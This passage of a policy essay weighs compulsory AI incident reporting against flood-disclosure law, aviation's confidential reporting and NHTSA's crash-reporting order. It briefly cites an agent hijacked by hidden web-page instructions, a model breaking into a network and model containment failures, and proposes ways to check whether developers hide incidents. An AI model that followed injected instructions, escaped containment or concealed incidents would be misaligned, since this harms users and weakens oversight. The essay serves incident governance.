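An AI developer built its model, ran the tests and keeps the records of what went wrong, whereas a home seller didn't cause the flood and may know nothing about it. This difference strengthens the case for compulsory AI reporting, because the duty falls on the company that created the danger and can describe it most easily. The sellers in *Easton v. Strassburger* resemble an AI developer more than most home sellers do, because they had built their house on badly compacted fill.

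The developer's advantage shrinks once other companies use the model. Suppose a hospital buys software that runs on the developer's model, and the software recommends a dangerous dose. The hospital sees the injured patient, while the developer may see only an ordinary exchange of text. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, software firms and other businesses, none of which sees them all. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of such a new technology. A rule that covers only developers should therefore work best for failures during training and testing, like the one that led OpenAI to pause in September.

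A buyer who learns that a house floods can walk away, but AI often harms third parties. Hugging Face could not have avoided the hack by declining to buy OpenAI's products. This weakens the flood studies as evidence for AI disclosure, because the benefit that Lee found came mainly from people settling elsewhere. Yet it strengthens the case for compulsion. A buyer can at least ask questions and refuse to sign, while a third party has nothing to bargain with. The report has to reach somebody who can make the developer change what it is doing. (Neighbours of a development on fill have the same problem, because they never get a disclosure form.)

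### Whether anyone can measure the danger

FEMA's maps are often wrong, but a buyer can still check the seller's answer against them, and a researcher can compare both with the next flood. AI reporting has no equivalent outside reference, and people don't even agree on how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a faulty update gives the same harmful answer in 10,000 conversations, one developer could report one incident and another 10,000. Early reports will therefore be hard to check or compare, which weakens the case for AI reporting in the short run.

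Compulsory reports could, however, supply part of the missing basis for comparison. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a public database of self-driving car incidents, which relies on news reports, with California's record of collisions, which companies testing these cars must report within ten days. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers used each record to sort the months into six phases of risk, the two agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

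Some of that mismatch is expected because the news database also included Teslas with human drivers and a few incidents outside California. But it had no incidents for more than half the months, while companies reported at least one collision every month. California also requires the companies to report how far their cars drive. Using that mileage, Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per million miles may have been falling while the raw count stayed flat, though the fall was not statistically significant.

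Floods also happen often enough for us to tell whether a rule works, but AI catastrophes may not. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and compulsory reporting halves it. The chance of ten years without one rises from 90% (0.99^10) to 95% (0.995^10), so we would learn almost nothing about the rule from ten such years. This weakens any claim that results will soon show reporting is worthwhile.

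It also makes near misses more valuable. If developers have 50 containment failures a year and better precautions cut that to 25, the drop would probably stand out from random variation within a year. Someone would still have to check that companies hadn't just stopped reporting failures.

### Dangerous details and a handful of companies

Telling a buyer about a flood zone doesn't make a flood more likely, but publishing how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. This risk weakens the case for publishing every detail, as the cryptography findings showed, but it weakens the case for telling the government much less.

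Confidential reports carry some risk too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain, including the agent's memory, its tools and how much it could do on its own. The experts warned that such reports could leak sensitive data. Like SB 53's opponents, they also worried that attackers could target the reporting system.

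Bommasani and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers can usually publish a general description of a risk, especially one that other models have already shown, but should first give details of a specific weakness to the people who can fix it. For example, the public could learn that hidden instructions on a web page had hijacked an agent, without seeing the instructions themselves.

The small number of leading AI developers strengthens the case for mandatory reporting. Californians sell hundreds of thousands of homes a year, far too many for officials to check, but a regulator could put inspectors inside every leading AI company. Abraham and colleagues note that Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after one of its cars killed someone in 2018. But people had copied deepfake software thousands of times before anyone tried to govern it, and the researchers' measure of deepfake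 risk stayed high for 43 months, until their data ended. Having few companies to inspect is therefore no advantage for any model whose weights are public.

The small number of AI companies also has drawbacks. They can organise against a rule more easily than millions of sellers can, and readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous report describes. Researchers will also find it harder to measure the rule's effect, because five or six developers may all come under it within a year or two, whereas Lee could compare states that adopted disclosure at different times.

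### Aviation's confidential reports

In aviation, by contrast, people report their own mistakes because doing so protects them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the reporting system in 1975, after a 1974 crash exposed a lack of information sharing, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report anything that might have endangered a flight. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who file them.

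Under the procedure in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first screens each report for accidents and crimes, and passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. It removes the identifying details from all other reports, returns the slip with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy of it. It can then warn the FAA about urgent dangers and publish what it learns. The FAA promises not to ask for the original reports or use them for enforcement.

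The FAA may still hear about a violation from another source. Even then, it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

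The best argument for protecting reporters from penalties is that a legal duty to report doesn't remove the fear of punishment. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that many people fail to report adverse vaccine reactions even when they have to, and suggest that such protection can help. An engineer who left a network connection open might report the mistake under rules like aviation's but hide it under a rule that only threatens fines. A developer could abuse the protection by filing a report whenever it expected trouble, but the FAA limits such abuse by excluding accidents and deliberate violations.

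The weakness of voluntary reporting is that authorities can ignore the reports. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board then found 15,214 earlier occasions, between October 2021 and December 2024, when a helicopter and a commercial plane came close there. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically, according to Michigan Public (2025). That is about two a month, or one for every 11,000 commercial operations at the airport.

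NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. The FAA had mostly reviewed the events one by one for rule violations, so it missed the pattern. Some staff also feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists the lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety problems behind the crash.

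### The crash order that Tesla opposed

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has instead compelled named companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but need an attentive driver. Its Standing General Order applies if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, it must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away within five days, and many less serious crashes monthly.

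The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts, so it can't gain time by investigating slowly. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report 36 days late could cost more than the $1 million maximum under SB 53. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened, which is probably often the most useful part.

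By December 2024 NHTSA's crash-reporting order had produced data on more than 2,700 crashes, and the data had influenced ten investigations and nine recalls, according to Reuters' *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*. NHTSA had also fined the self-driving company Cruise $1.5 million for failing to report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. That month Reuters reported that President Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the order. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump. Reuters could not establish whether Musk had influenced the recommendation, but a source said that Tesla executives had discussed with him the need to push for scrapping the order. The trade group for most other major carmakers had also called the order burdensome.

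Tesla had a reasonable complaint. It had reported more than four fifths of the driver-assistance crashes, but it also had more such cars on the road and collected far more crash data than its rivals, according to NPR (2025). Suppose two carmakers have equally safe cars and 100 crashes each. One records crashes automatically and learns of 90, while the other relies on customer reports and learns of 20. The first will look 4.5 times as dangerous. AI developers that monitor their models closely could likewise look more dangerous than those that don't.

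NHTSA kept the order but loosened it from June 2025. It extended the deadline for the most urgent reports from one day to five and set a $1,000 damage threshold for some minor self-driving crashes. Companies also no longer have to file monthly statements when they have no crashes to report. That saves paperwork, but NHTSA can no longer tell from the filings whether a company had no crashes or forgot to report them. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies spend less time on unnecessary process, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

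NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that the order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The agency declined to require near-miss reports, total mileage or outside verification, partly to avoid extra work. Mileage figures would have answered part of Tesla's complaint by letting readers adjust crash counts for the size of each fleet, though not for how well each company detects crashes. The current order expires in April 2028. NHTSA plans to write it into permanent regulations, which will give carmakers another chance to change it.

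NHTSA has also questioned whether Tesla complied. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent in September 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain about 120 reports, many of which the company had filed several months or more after the crash. Early information pointed to faulty communication equipment in the cars as one possible cause of the delays. NHTSA can look for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and customer complaints, but a failure inside an AI company's data centre may not appear in any such source.

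Each system deals with some of the six differences better than flood disclosure does:

| Difference between floods and AI | Aviation reporting | Crash order |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows its model best | Better: the people who saw the problem can report it | Better: an unverified claim starts the deadline |
| The victims may be third parties | Better, if the FAA acts on the reports | Better: it covers pedestrians and can lead to recalls |
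| AI has no outside yardstick | No better: voluntary reports don't give a reliable count | Partly better: a crash is easy to define, but mileage is missing |
| Catastrophes are rare | Better: it collects near misses | Partly better: it covers some minor crashes |
| Details can be dangerous | Partly better: NASA can warn the FAA before publishing | No better: NHTSA publishes most of each report |
| A few companies build the models | No better: removing names may not hide the company | Better: NHTSA can name each company and question it |

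### How to tell the four readings apart

The four readings of the flood record lead to different expectations for AI reporting over the next few years, and more than one could turn out to be right.

| Reading | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards stay hidden unless the law compels disclosure | Auditors, victims or employees reveal incidents that developers knew about and didn't report | Developers keep publishing embarrassing failures that no law covers |
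| Mandates spread bad information | Developers that monitor their models best file the most reports and lose customers for it | Developers with more reports also do worse in independent audits |
| Industry backs disclosure that shifts liability | Developers support wider reporting if it protects them from lawsuits, and oppose it otherwise | Developers support wider reporting that also makes them liable to third parties |
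| Disclosure alone changes little | Reports are accurate, but the same failures recur and customers stay | A reported type of failure becomes rarer, including at other companies |

If California's first yearly summary, in 2027, gives only a total, it will be a weak test of whether developers are hiding incidents. SB 53's definitions are so narrow that the state might receive no reports even from honest developers. Suppose the chance of no reports is 80% if developers are honest and 90% if they are hiding incidents. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should respond to a total of zero by raising their estimate of the chance of hiding only from 50% to 53%. A large total would be more informative, because it would show that developers do report serious failures when the law requires it.

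Comparing a developer's reports with a separate list of incidents would tell us more. Suppose a developer reports 10 incidents in a year, its auditors independently find 20, and 5 are on both lists. The developer reported a quarter of what the auditors found, so its 10 reports suggest a true total of about 40. The real number is probably higher, because obvious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. The auditors could check whether the developer's staff had known about the 15 incidents it didn't report. If they had, the developer was hiding them. If nobody had noticed, the reports mainly measure how hard the developer looks, as critics of mandates would expect.

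New York's first summary, due in 2028, will allow another check. Because the two states define incidents almost identically, they should receive similar numbers of reports for the same period. A large gap would suggest that developers were interpreting the definition to suit themselves or missing deadlines.

Finding out whether disclosure changes anything will take longer, as the contrast between Palm's early survey and Lee's later census data suggests. One summary won't show whether the same failures keep happening, but a few years of reports may be enough, because AI companies can change their practices faster than people move house.
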